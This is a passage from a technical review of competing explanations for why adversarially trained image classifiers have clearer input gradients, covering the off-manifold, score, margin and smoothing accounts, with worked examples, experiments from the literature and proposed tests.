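with the minus sign for class A and the plus sign for class B. Subtracting one from the other gives the log-odds of class A and their gradient:

$$\log\frac{p(A\mid x)}{p(B\mid x)}=\frac{2\rho\,x_Sx_D}{1-\rho^2},\qquad \nabla_x=\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}\,(x_D,\,x_S)$$

For ρ = 0.8 and the image (1, 0.5), the gradient is (2.2, 4.4), so it is twice as large on the supposed distractor as on the signal. The definition also doesn't determine which pixel is the signal here, because masking either one works equally well.

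*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a related example in which only one of two features depends on the class. The other is a suppressor variable, a feature that is independent of the class but helps to predict it in combination with other features. Suppose x₁ is the class, coded as ±1, plus some noise, and x₂ is the same noise alone. Then x₁ − x₂ recovers the class exactly. More generally, if the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the optimal classifier's weight on x₂ is −c·s₁/s₂ times its weight on x₁. For c = 0.8 and the variances plotted in the paper, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the two weights are almost equal in size.

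This also contradicts Srinivas and colleagues' claim that, in a linear model, the weight on a pixel uncorrelated with the label must be zero to minimise the squared error. Suppressors can easily occur in photographs. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of a background that shows the lighting conditions. A classifier could use it to correct the apparent brightness of the object.

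### The condition the theorem needs

The third step holds if the distractor is independent of the class once the signal is known:

$$p(x_D\mid x_S,y)=p(x_D\mid x_S)$$

where x_S and x_D now stand for all the signal pixels and all the distractor pixels. The density of a class is then p(x_S|y)·p(x_D|x_S). Only the second factor contains x_D, and it is the same for every class, so it cancels.

Srinivas and colleagues apply their theorem to data blurred with noise, which can break this condition. Suppose the signal determines the class, and the background, a distractor, is correlated with the signal. Without noise, the background adds no information about the class beyond what the signal provides. If noise hides part of the signal, the background helps to reconstruct it, and the optimal classifier will use the background. If the distractor is instead independent of the signal and the class jointly,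 it remains so after independent noise is added to each pixel.

Even this requires the same pixels to be irrelevant in every image. If the object can appear in different places, a pixel that is background in one image may belong to the object in another.

### BlockMNIST

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the class-relevant and class-irrelevant parts of each image are in separate blocks. Each image stacks two 28 × 28 pixel blocks in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square with two diagonals and is the same for both classes.

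Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. But the ordinary networks' logit gradients highlighted both blocks, while the gradients of networks adversarially trained with Euclidean radii of 2 and 4 highlighted only the digit. A version of the experiment with all ten digits gave the same result.

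Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage", in which a gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. To test the idea, they trained ordinary networks on images where the digit was always at the top. The gradients then highlighted only the digit, which rules out the possibility that ordinary networks generally highlight any visible object.

They also analyse a simpler dataset. In the version used in the experiments, each input has ten entries. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and all the others are zero. They prove that an infinitely wide two-layer network with the largest possible margin can have a loss gradient of equal size on all five class-relevant entries and zero on the rest. Ordinary networks behaved this way in the experiments. A network trained to resist changes of up to 0.35 per entry instead had a gradient concentrated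 on the one nonzero entry.

A classifier that adds up the first five entries gets +1 for a clean positive example, but an attacker can lower the sum by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 and change its sign. A classifier that ignores any entry smaller than 0.5 in size resists the attack, because the signal stays at least 0.65 and the other entries never exceed 0.35. Near a clean input, this classifier's output depends only on the signal, which explains the robust network's gradient.

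The Bayes-optimal classifier of slightly blurred data doesn't behave this way. For the input whose first entry is +1, the nearest inputs of the other class have −1 in one of the other four relevant entries, at a distance of √2, while the one with −1 in the first entry is at a distance of 2. As the noise goes to zero, the direction of the log-odds gradient therefore approaches that of (1, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has 20% of its squared length outside the input's signal. This contradicts the theorem, because the other nine entries are zero in this input and count as its distractor. With more noise, the gradient's five relevant entries become more equal.

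So on this dataset, stronger blurring of the data increases leakage, whereas adversarial training reduced it. The BlockMNIST results are also hard to explain by smoothing. Shah and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to ordinary networks at three noise levels, and the maps still highlighted the null block. Averaging an ordinary network's gradients therefore doesn't reproduce the effect of adversarial training, although training on noisy images might.

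*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives another possible reason for blank regions. When the attack limits the change to each pixel value, adversarial training acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This penalty can push small entries to zero, so a gradient could vanish on irrelevant pixels for reasons unrelated to a manifold. But this can't fully explain the blank regions, because the robust networks on BlockMNIST were trained against Euclidean attacks, which penalise the gradient's Euclidean length.

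### Testing where the information is

For real photographs, Shah and colleagues introduced a measure called DiffROAR, which doesn't require a known mask:

1. Rank each image's pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

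A positive value means the pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than those with small gradients, and a random ranking gives zero on average. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, ordinary residual networks had negative values whenever k was below 40%. Adversarially trained networks had positive values, which grew with the radius. For three other architectures on CIFAR-10, with k = 20%, the values were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training with a limit of 6/255 per pixel value.

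Loss gradients gave the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on g, the function you can add to every logit. Shah and colleagues also checked whether ordinary gradients are poor because they retain randomness from the initial weights. Gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them, which suggests that the kind of leftover randomness Melamed and colleagues describe plays little part in these networks.

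A high DiffROAR value doesn't require the gradient to have the right direction, since the ranking ignores signs. The choice of pixels can also reveal the class. If a gradient traces a ship's outline, the positions of the remaining pixels show the ship's shape, whatever their values. Replacing the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros didn't change the results, but noise doesn't fully hide those positions either. Ranking pixels with an edge detector would show how high a DiffROAR value outlines alone can produce.

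### A digit and the letter A

Srinivas and colleagues adapted BlockMNIST to test their hypothesis. Their images are 56 × 28 pixels and contain an MNIST digit with the letter "A" placed randomly above or below it. They trained one ResNet-18 ordinarily and another adversarially, with Euclidean radii drawn from 1, 4 and 8. They then added noise to only the digit or only the letter and measured each network's robustness. Both networks were more robust to noise on the letter than on the digit, but the difference was much larger, in relative terms, for the adversarially trained network. That network's gradients also looked perceptually aligned.

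They take this as evidence that robust networks' gradients follow the signal manifold. But the letter is the same "A" in every image and varies only in position. Any small change to it is normal to both the manifold of the whole data and the signal manifold, while changes to the digit are partly tangent to both. The original off-manifold account therefore predicts the same result, so the experiment can't show that the signal manifold is the one that matters.

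A fixed distractor also doesn't distinguish the conditional score from the posterior gradient at clean images. If the letter is always the same, changing a clean "A" would only make it less probable, so at low noise the conditional score is close to zero there. The same is true of BlockMNIST's null block. The two gradients would differ on slightly noisy images, where the conditional score points towards cleaning up the letter and the posterior gradient doesn't.

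*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) used synthetic images with three regions: an uninformative background, an area that shows where the object is, and features that distinguish the classes. The saliency maps of an ordinary ResNet-34 highlighted the location area more clearly than the distinguishing features. With regularised adversarial training, the distinguishing features stood out more, especially at their edges. This result fits a posterior gradient better than a conditional score, which should also reflect the part of the object that all classes share.

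The advantage of robust training may be limited to simple tasks. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) found that adversarially trained networks' gradients were generally better at ignoring spurious objects when the task needed only simple reasoning, but every method's performance still dropped sharply when the reasoning was more complex.

### Backgrounds in real photographs

Photographs give nearly the opposite result. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped into ten classes. As in the experiment with the letter "A", they added noise to the object or the background separately. If a_fg and a_bg are a network's accuracies under each kind of noise and ā is their average, its relative foreground sensitivity is

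$$\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator makes networks with different overall robustness comparable. Higher values mean that the network relies more on the object. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any group tested, well below ordinary ResNets. The training radius made little difference.

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much the accuracy of 20 adversarially trained ResNets fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. The relative drop was 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for one trained against Euclidean attacks of radius 5. Nine of the ten networks trained against Euclidean attacks had a larger absolute drop than the ordinary networks, as did five of the ten trained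 against attacks with per-pixel limits.

They explain this with a linear model in which the label depends only on "core" features, and "spurious" features are correlated with these. An ordinary model ignores the spurious features. Under a Euclidean attack, using them forces the attacker to spread a fixed budget over more features. For this attack, setting the derivative of their loss to zero gives

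$$w=(\Sigma+cI)^{-1}\Sigma\,w_0$$

where w₀ contains the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and c grows from zero as the attack gets stronger. These are also the best weights for features with added noise of variance c, as in the Gaussian classification model. With one core and one spurious feature, each of variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8, the spurious feature's share of the squared weight is 0% at c = 0, 10% at c = 0.25 and 26% at c = 1. So robust training can move the gradient onto irrelevant pixels even when the label is independent of them given the signal.

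These findings don't contradict those on BlockMNIST. Unlike the backgrounds in BlockMNIST, water is statistically informative about ships, so it isn't a distractor under the definition of Srinivas and colleagues, even if people consider it irrelevant. The drops in accuracy also don't measure input gradients directly. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues compared the object outlines with maps from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at an inner layer of the network to highlight regions of the image. On average, the maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree across networks, despite the large differences in relative foreground sensitivity. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a robust network's gradient on a photograph marks only the object.

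### What the tangent fraction counts

If an irrelevant object varies between images, its variations are tangent to the data manifold. A gradient that lies entirely on that object can then have a tangent fraction of 1, the same as a gradient that lies on the signal. The CIFAR-10 fractions of Bordt and colleagues therefore can't show how much of a robust gradient concerns the object, since many of the 144 estimated tangent directions presumably change the background. (A gradient on a fixed distractor, such as the letter "A", would lower the fraction.)

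One remedy is to also project the gradient v onto the signal's tangent directions alone and report ‖P_S v‖/‖v‖, where P_S is that projection. A suitable test would place two independently generated MNIST32 digits side by side, with the label depending only on the left one. The image has 2,048 pixels, and each digit's tangent space is known exactly and has 10 dimensions. The right digit varies independently of the left digit and the class, so the theorem's stronger condition holds.

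| Gradient | Tangent fraction | Signal's tangent fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent, on the left digit only | 1 | 1 |
| Tangent, equally long on both digits | 1 | 0.71 |
| Tangent, on the right digit only | 1 | 0 |
| Random vector (typical value) | 0.099 | 0.070 |

The posterior gradient should resemble the first row if the classes share a smooth manifold, as assumed earlier for MNIST32. The part of the conditional score that runs along the manifold should resemble the second row. Under the signal-manifold hypothesis, robust training should move gradients towards the first row. A classifier whose logits approximate log densities should instead keep a substantial part of its logit gradient on the right digit.

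## Which results separate the explanations

On some data, no measurement of the gradient can separate the four accounts. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a flat k-dimensional subspace, with means μ and −μ in that subspace. Within each class, the images have the same Gaussian variance s² in every direction of the subspace and don't vary at all outside it. If P projects onto the subspace, the covariance matrix is s²P, and all the reference directions come out the same:

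- The most robust linear classifier has weights (s²P + cI)⁻¹μ, by the formula for Gaussian classes given earlier. This equals μ/(s² + c).
- The difference between the two classes' scores at noise level σ is 2μ/(s² + σ²).
- The maximum-margin direction needs an idealisation, because unlimited Gaussian samples would overlap. When k is large, nearly all images of a class lie about s√k from its mean. If images fill these two spheres evenly and the spheres don't touch, the closest points of opposite classes lie on the line between the means, so the maximum-margin weights point along μ.
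- The vector μ lies in the subspace, so projecting it onto the tangent space changes nothing.
- Averaging a linear function over noise leaves its gradient unchanged.

Every account therefore predicts a gradient along μ, so observing one would not separate them. The ideal direction is also the same at every radius, including zero, so robust training changes only the gradient's length. Srinivas and colleagues support the off-manifold account by noting that weight decay keeps a linear model's weights in the span of the data, but this is equally compatible with the other accounts.

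Only the claim that a single logit's gradient equals the conditional score can fail here. For an image x in the subspace, the score of the first class is (μ − x)/(s² + σ²). This vector points from the image to the class mean, and its component along μ averages to zero.

### Unequal variances break the tie

The explanations make different predictions when the data varies more in some directions than in others. The two-pixel example from the radius sweep has variances of 1 and 0.01 and class means of ±(1, 0.3), with the first pixel as the manifold. The table also gives the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, where distances for misclassified images are negative.

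| Radius ε | Tangent fraction | Cosine with the clean score difference | Cosine with the score difference at σ = 0.5 | Average distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

The average distance to the boundary keeps increasing along with the tangent fraction, even after agreement with both score differences starts to fall. For weights w, the average distance is w·μ/‖w‖, which is largest when w points along μ. In this Gaussian model, w approaches that direction as the radius increases, whatever the covariance. Measuring all four quantities in one series of networks would therefore be much more informative than measuring any one of them.

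### The margin account

Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an image and a gradient as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla f_i(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f_i(x)\|}$$

where f_i is the logit of the predicted class. This is the length of the image's projection onto the gradient's direction, so its units are those of pixel values. In the linear case without an offset, it equals the distance to the boundary.

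They extend this to networks without bias terms, the constants that each layer normally adds. With the usual activation max(z, 0), doubling an image's pixel values doubles every logit of such a network. Euler's theorem for functions of this kind gives f(x) = ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩. Writing h for the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its closest rival, we get

$$\frac{h(x)}{\|\nabla h(x)\|}=\frac{\langle x,\nabla h(x)\rangle}{\|\nabla h(x)\|}$$

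The left side is a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, and the right side is the alignment for h. In a network without biases, a correlation between the two follows from an identity, as does the correlation between off-manifold robustness and the tangent fraction. Biases add a term β to h(x), so the estimated distance can exceed the alignment by up to |β|/‖∇h‖.

To test the relation in ordinary architectures, Etmann and colleagues used a gradient penalty to train 16 networks on MNIST and to fine-tune an ImageNet network at seven penalty strengths. They attacked 1,000 validation images per network. The median alignment rose with the median length of a successful attack, but on MNIST it levelled off from a median estimated distance of about 2.4, where the bias terms started to make up much more of the difference between logits.

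The relation was much weaker for individual images. Alignment and estimated distance were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The estimated distances agreed well with the perturbation lengths found by a strong attack on both datasets, so poor estimates can't explain the difference. Etmann and colleagues attribute it to ImageNet networks being far from linear.

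They also report that the inner product between image and normalised gradient had a median of about zero in their ImageNet network. The gradient therefore pointed away from the image about as often as towards it, and the median alignment measured only how widely the inner products spread around zero. As shown earlier for cosines, this spread grows when a gradient becomes smoother, even if the gradient is unrelated to the image. The rise on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that robust gradients resemble their images more closely. Reporting the signed values would have tested for that resemblance directly.

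A network without a decision boundary can also have clearer gradients. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) trains networks on CIFAR-10 to produce representations that retain information about perturbed images, rather than to predict classes. The gradients of this training objective looked less noisy and more like the photographs than those of a network trained without the robust objective. The comparison is visual, but if it holds up, margins between classes can't be the whole explanation.

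### Sparse training data

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, give a reason why gradients might point along the image itself. They consider datasets so sparse that a model can change its loss on one example without affecting the others. They call a classifier "normal-aligned" if every logit's gradient at each training input is a multiple of that input. (The word "normal" here has nothing to do with the normal space of a manifold.)

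Their first theorem limits the squared size of the gradients plus that of the offsets at each training point, and finds the classifier with the lowest loss. Near a point x, write the logits as Jx + b, where the rows of J are the logit gradients and b contains the offsets. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. Split each row of J into a part parallel to x and a part perpendicular to it.
2. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to Jx, so it doesn't change the loss at x.
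3. It still uses up some of the size limit, so the best classifier has no perpendicular part.

Srinivas and colleagues make the same argument for dense data, where the component of the gradient normal to the manifold has a disadvantage and no benefit. Sparse data constrain the output along only one direction at each example, rather than along the whole tangent space as dense data do. The margin and off-manifold accounts could therefore describe the same mechanism at two sampling densities.

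A second theorem is that the normal-aligned classifier is also as robust as possible at its training points, among locally linear classifiers whose offset is limited relative to the gradient. This follows from the formula for the distance to the boundary, (w·x + b₀)/‖w‖, where w is the difference between two logits' gradients and b₀ is the difference between their offsets. If b₀/‖w‖ is limited, the distance is largest when w is parallel to x.

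Walker and colleagues measured the average absolute cosine between each input and the direction that changes the network's outputs most. Adding augmented images to a subset of MNIST lowered this cosine, as the theory predicts for denser data. Larger networks had higher cosines on a fixed amount of CIFAR-10 data. On tabular datasets, a change to a kernel method raised the cosine from 0.31 to 0.38, reduced the success rate of attacks from 71.6% to 68.3%, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The absolute cosine has the same weakness as Etmann and colleagues' measure, so the image results would be more convincing with signed cosines or a comparison with shuffled images.

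Walker and colleagues also connect this with smoothing. Training only at x can't remove the part of the gradient perpendicular to x, because that part doesn't affect the output there. It does affect the output when noise is added to x, so they penalise changes in output under small Gaussian noise, a penalty similar to the smoothness penalty in the radius sweep. Although the noise doesn't favour the direction of x, the gradient's component in that direction survives because removing it would raise the classification loss.

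### Two versions of the smoothing account

Averaging a function over Gaussian noise with standard deviation s multiplies a wave sin(ω·x) by exp(−s²‖ω‖²/2), where ω sets the wave's direction and frequency. With s = 0.1, a wave that repeats every 0.1 units almost disappears, while one that repeats every unit keeps 82% of its height. Averaging therefore removes parts of the gradient that vary quickly as the image changes.

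This differs from removing speckle from a picture of the gradient. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so averaging can't change it, even if the weights are speckled. In the two-pixel example, SmoothGrad would return the ordinary classifier's weights, (1, 30), at any noise level, while robust training with a radius of 0.35 gives (0.80, 1.15).

The smoothing account must therefore be split into two versions. In the averaging version, a robust network's gradient is an ordinary network's gradient averaged over noise. In the blurred-data version, robust training produces roughly the best classifier for noisy images. The linear example rules out the averaging version as a general explanation. The BlockMNIST result counts against it in deep networks, because SmoothGrad on ordinary networks still highlighted the irrelevant block.

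*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) offers some support for smoothness as a cause. It adds a training term that keeps the gradient at an image similar to the gradient at a nearby image, chosen by an attack to make the two gradients differ. On MNIST, this also made the gradients of unperturbed images clearer and had little effect on accuracy. The term doesn't involve the manifold, score or margin, but the network might still satisfy it by changing its gradients in any of the ways the other explanations describe.

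### Predictions compared

The table uses a specific version of each account. "Score, one logit" means each logit is a log density of the data up to a constant, and "score, probabilities" means only the posterior gradient matches a difference of scores. Both refer to clean data, blurred just enough to have a density. The margin column assumes gradients turn towards the image itself, and the smoothing column uses the blurred-data version. "Silent" means neither outcome would count against the account.

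| Result | Off-manifold | Score, one logit | Score, probabilities | Margin | Smoothing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment rises with robustness | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Observed |
| Similarity to a score at fixed σ falls at high robustness | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Predicted | Observed |
| Tangent fraction rises at images on a shared manifold | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Silent | Predicted | Observed |
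| Logit gradient matches the conditional score just off the manifold | Excluded | Predicted | Silent | Silent | Silent | Untested |
| Posterior gradient matches the score difference | Silent | Predicted | Predicted | Silent | Predicted | Untested |
| Gradient vanishes on a fixed distractor | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Excluded | Predicted | Observed |
| Gradient vanishes on a varying, independent distractor | Silent | Excluded | Predicted | Excluded | Predicted | Untested |
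| Best-matching σ grows with the training radius | Silent | Excluded | Excluded | Silent | Predicted | Untested |
| Shifting the pixel origin before training changes the gradient | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Predicted | Excluded | Untested |
| Crude gradient targets make a network robust | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Predicted | Observed |

"Untested" refers to comparisons with robust classifiers on images. The observed results differ in strength. For example, the fall at high robustness depends on LPIPS, while the rise in the tangent fraction on generated digits uses exact tangent spaces. The tangent fraction row assumes that the manifold is nearly flat and that the directions along it carry class information.

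The fixed-distractor result is the only observed result that contradicts any of the explanations. BlockMNIST's irrelevant block contains a bright square, so a gradient that copied the image would show the square. The gradients of robust networks did not show it, which rules out exact copying but not the weaker relation between average alignment and distance that Etmann and colleagues claim.

For the varying distractor, Srinivas and colleagues' refinement with a signal manifold predicts that the gradient vanishes, while the original off-manifold account allows it to be nonzero. The mark for smoothing assumes that the distractor is independent of both the signal and the class.

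The smoothing column has the most confirmed predictions, partly because its blurred-data version already includes a difference of scores. That version is a score explanation with an adjustable noise level, which makes it easier to fit. The row on σ is therefore the most important test of the smoothing explanation, because it ties the noise level to the training radius.

Ganz and colleagues obtained substantial robustness with a crude target, pointing gradients at a single picture per class. The smoothing account predicts this if, as argued earlier, the training term mainly suppresses erratic gradients, but nobody has checked whether it does. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used another rough guide, a fixed saliency map of each training image, to imitate adversarial training. This improved robustness on datasets including CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Finer maps helped more,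 which suggests that location matters as well as general smoothing.

Some newer papers treat the question as settled despite the gaps in the table. Zaher and colleagues write that off-manifold robustness forces gradients to lie approximately in the tangent spaces, and they cite this as a reason to build their image distance on robust networks. Their method needs structured gradients, which robust networks have under any of the four accounts.

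### The dimension of confidently classified regions

Salvatore and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the region of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has far fewer dimensions in robust networks than in non-robust ones. This seems to suggest that robust networks confine each class to something like the data manifold.

They sampled each region by starting from uniform random noise and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability exceeded 90%. They then computed the effective dimension of the resulting images, using the same formula as for the cosines earlier. The effective dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks they studied. It was about 10 for the real images of a class. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

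The starting noise makes these numbers harder to interpret. Uniform noise has equal variance in every direction, so its effective dimension is 3,072. Ordinary networks become confident after a very small change to the noise, so their samples are still almost entirely the original noise. The value of 3,060 shows that almost any noise image is close to one the network confidently classifies as "cat", but it is weak evidence about the shape of the cat region.

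A low effective dimension doesn't require a thin region either. Suppose a robust network's samples keep all their starting noise, which has a total variance of 256, and following the gradient adds a total variance of 100, spread evenly over 20 directions. The effective dimension is then about 236, although the samples still vary in all 3,072 directions. Real samples probably lose some noise, because pixel values can't leave their allowed range. Computing the effective dimension of the changes to the noise, instead of the final images, would remove most of this problem.

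An earlier method gave the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for confident inputs within random flat slices of pixel space. In three dimensions, a random plane usually meets a given line, but a random line usually misses it. Similarly, the dimension of the smallest slice that reliably meets a region indicates how many dimensions the region lacks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's class regions all had more than 3,000 dimensions. Networks that performed better, and those more robust to corrupted images, had regions of higher dimension.

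The two papers share two authors, Fort and Ganguli, but one tests robustness to corruption and the other tests adversarial robustness. They also measure dimension differently. The slice method measures how wide a region appears from a training image, while the other method measures how samples grown from noise vary. Both results can therefore be correct. Running both methods on the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition of dimension.

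The off-manifold account doesn't predict that a classifier's confident regions are thin, meaning that they stay close to the manifold. Take a linear classifier whose weights w lie in the data's subspace, so that its gradient has a tangent fraction of 1. It is confident wherever w·x exceeds some threshold. This half-space extends without limit in every direction normal to the data, because the classifier ignores those directions. For the region to be thin, confidence would have to fall as an image moved away from the manifold, which would make the classifier sensitive to normal directions. A network could have both a tangent gradient and a thin confident region only if its confidence were flat in the normal directions at the manifold and fell further out.

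The samples' main directions of variation overlapped with those of real images only slightly more than expected by chance. But samples from robust networks had proportionally less fine detail than samples from ordinary networks, which brought their frequency spectrum closer to that of photographs. Together, these results fit smoother gradients better than gradients that follow the manifold.

A few classes in the most robust networks produced recognisable pictures. In one network that resisted 71% of attacks, these were a horse, a dog and a deer, with effective dimensions of 140, 133 and 80. A network that resisted 43% produced only unrecognisable samples. Weakly robust networks can have meaningful gradients at real photographs, so the difference may come from starting at uniform noise, far from any training image. The study therefore tests image generation and does not establish whether gradients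 at real images are tangent to the manifold.

### The most informative tests

Three experiments would fill the most useful gaps in the table. One is the joint sweep of training radius and noise level described earlier. If the best-matching σ grows with the radius, robust networks aren't simply getting closer to the score of clean data. Recording the average distance to the boundary in the same networks would also show whether that distance keeps growing after the similarity to a given score peaks, as it does in the Gaussian model.

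The second test uses pairs of generated digits in which only the left digit determines the label. If a robust network's logit gradient stays large on the right digit while its posterior gradient vanishes there, the result would support reading logits as log densities. If both vanish, the network has learned class probabilities without modelling the whole image in its logits. If the posterior gradient stays large on the right digit but remains tangent to the data manifold, only the broad form of the off-manifold account would be consistent with the result. Researchers should repeat the test with several optimisers, because logit gradients also depend on how the network was trained.

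Testing the margin account requires a different experiment, in which one can train the same architecture on white digits on black and on the inverted images. Inverting an image x, with pixel values from 0 to 1, gives 1 − x. This leaves the tangent space unchanged and reverses the sign of the score, so under the other accounts the gradient should only change sign. If the gradient follows the image, it should instead move to the white background, which holds all of the inverted image's squared length and none of the original's when the original has fully white strokes on black.

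This test should skip the usual subtraction of an average from the pixel values, which would move the origin again. It should also use several training set sizes, because under Walker and colleagues' theory the gradient should follow the image most closely when there are few examples. If the gradient moves to the background with 500 training digits but not with 60,000, the margin account would be right for sparse data and the others for dense data.

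### One fact at several levels

Some pairs of accounts don't need an experiment to decide between them, because in the Gaussian model they are compatible descriptions of the same weights, (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ. In the smoothing account, robust training adds variance c to every direction. In the score account, the resulting vector is a difference of scores at noise level √c. In the off-manifold account, the components along which the data vary least shrink first. In the margin account, the average distance to the boundary increases.

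These descriptions conflict only when someone strengthens one of them, for example by claiming that the score is that of clean data, that normal directions never carry class information, or that the gradient copies the image. Deep networks may not follow the Gaussian model, and then one description could hold without the others. A network's gradients might be tangent to the data manifold but match no score at any noise level, in which case the off-manifold account could still hold but the score account would not.
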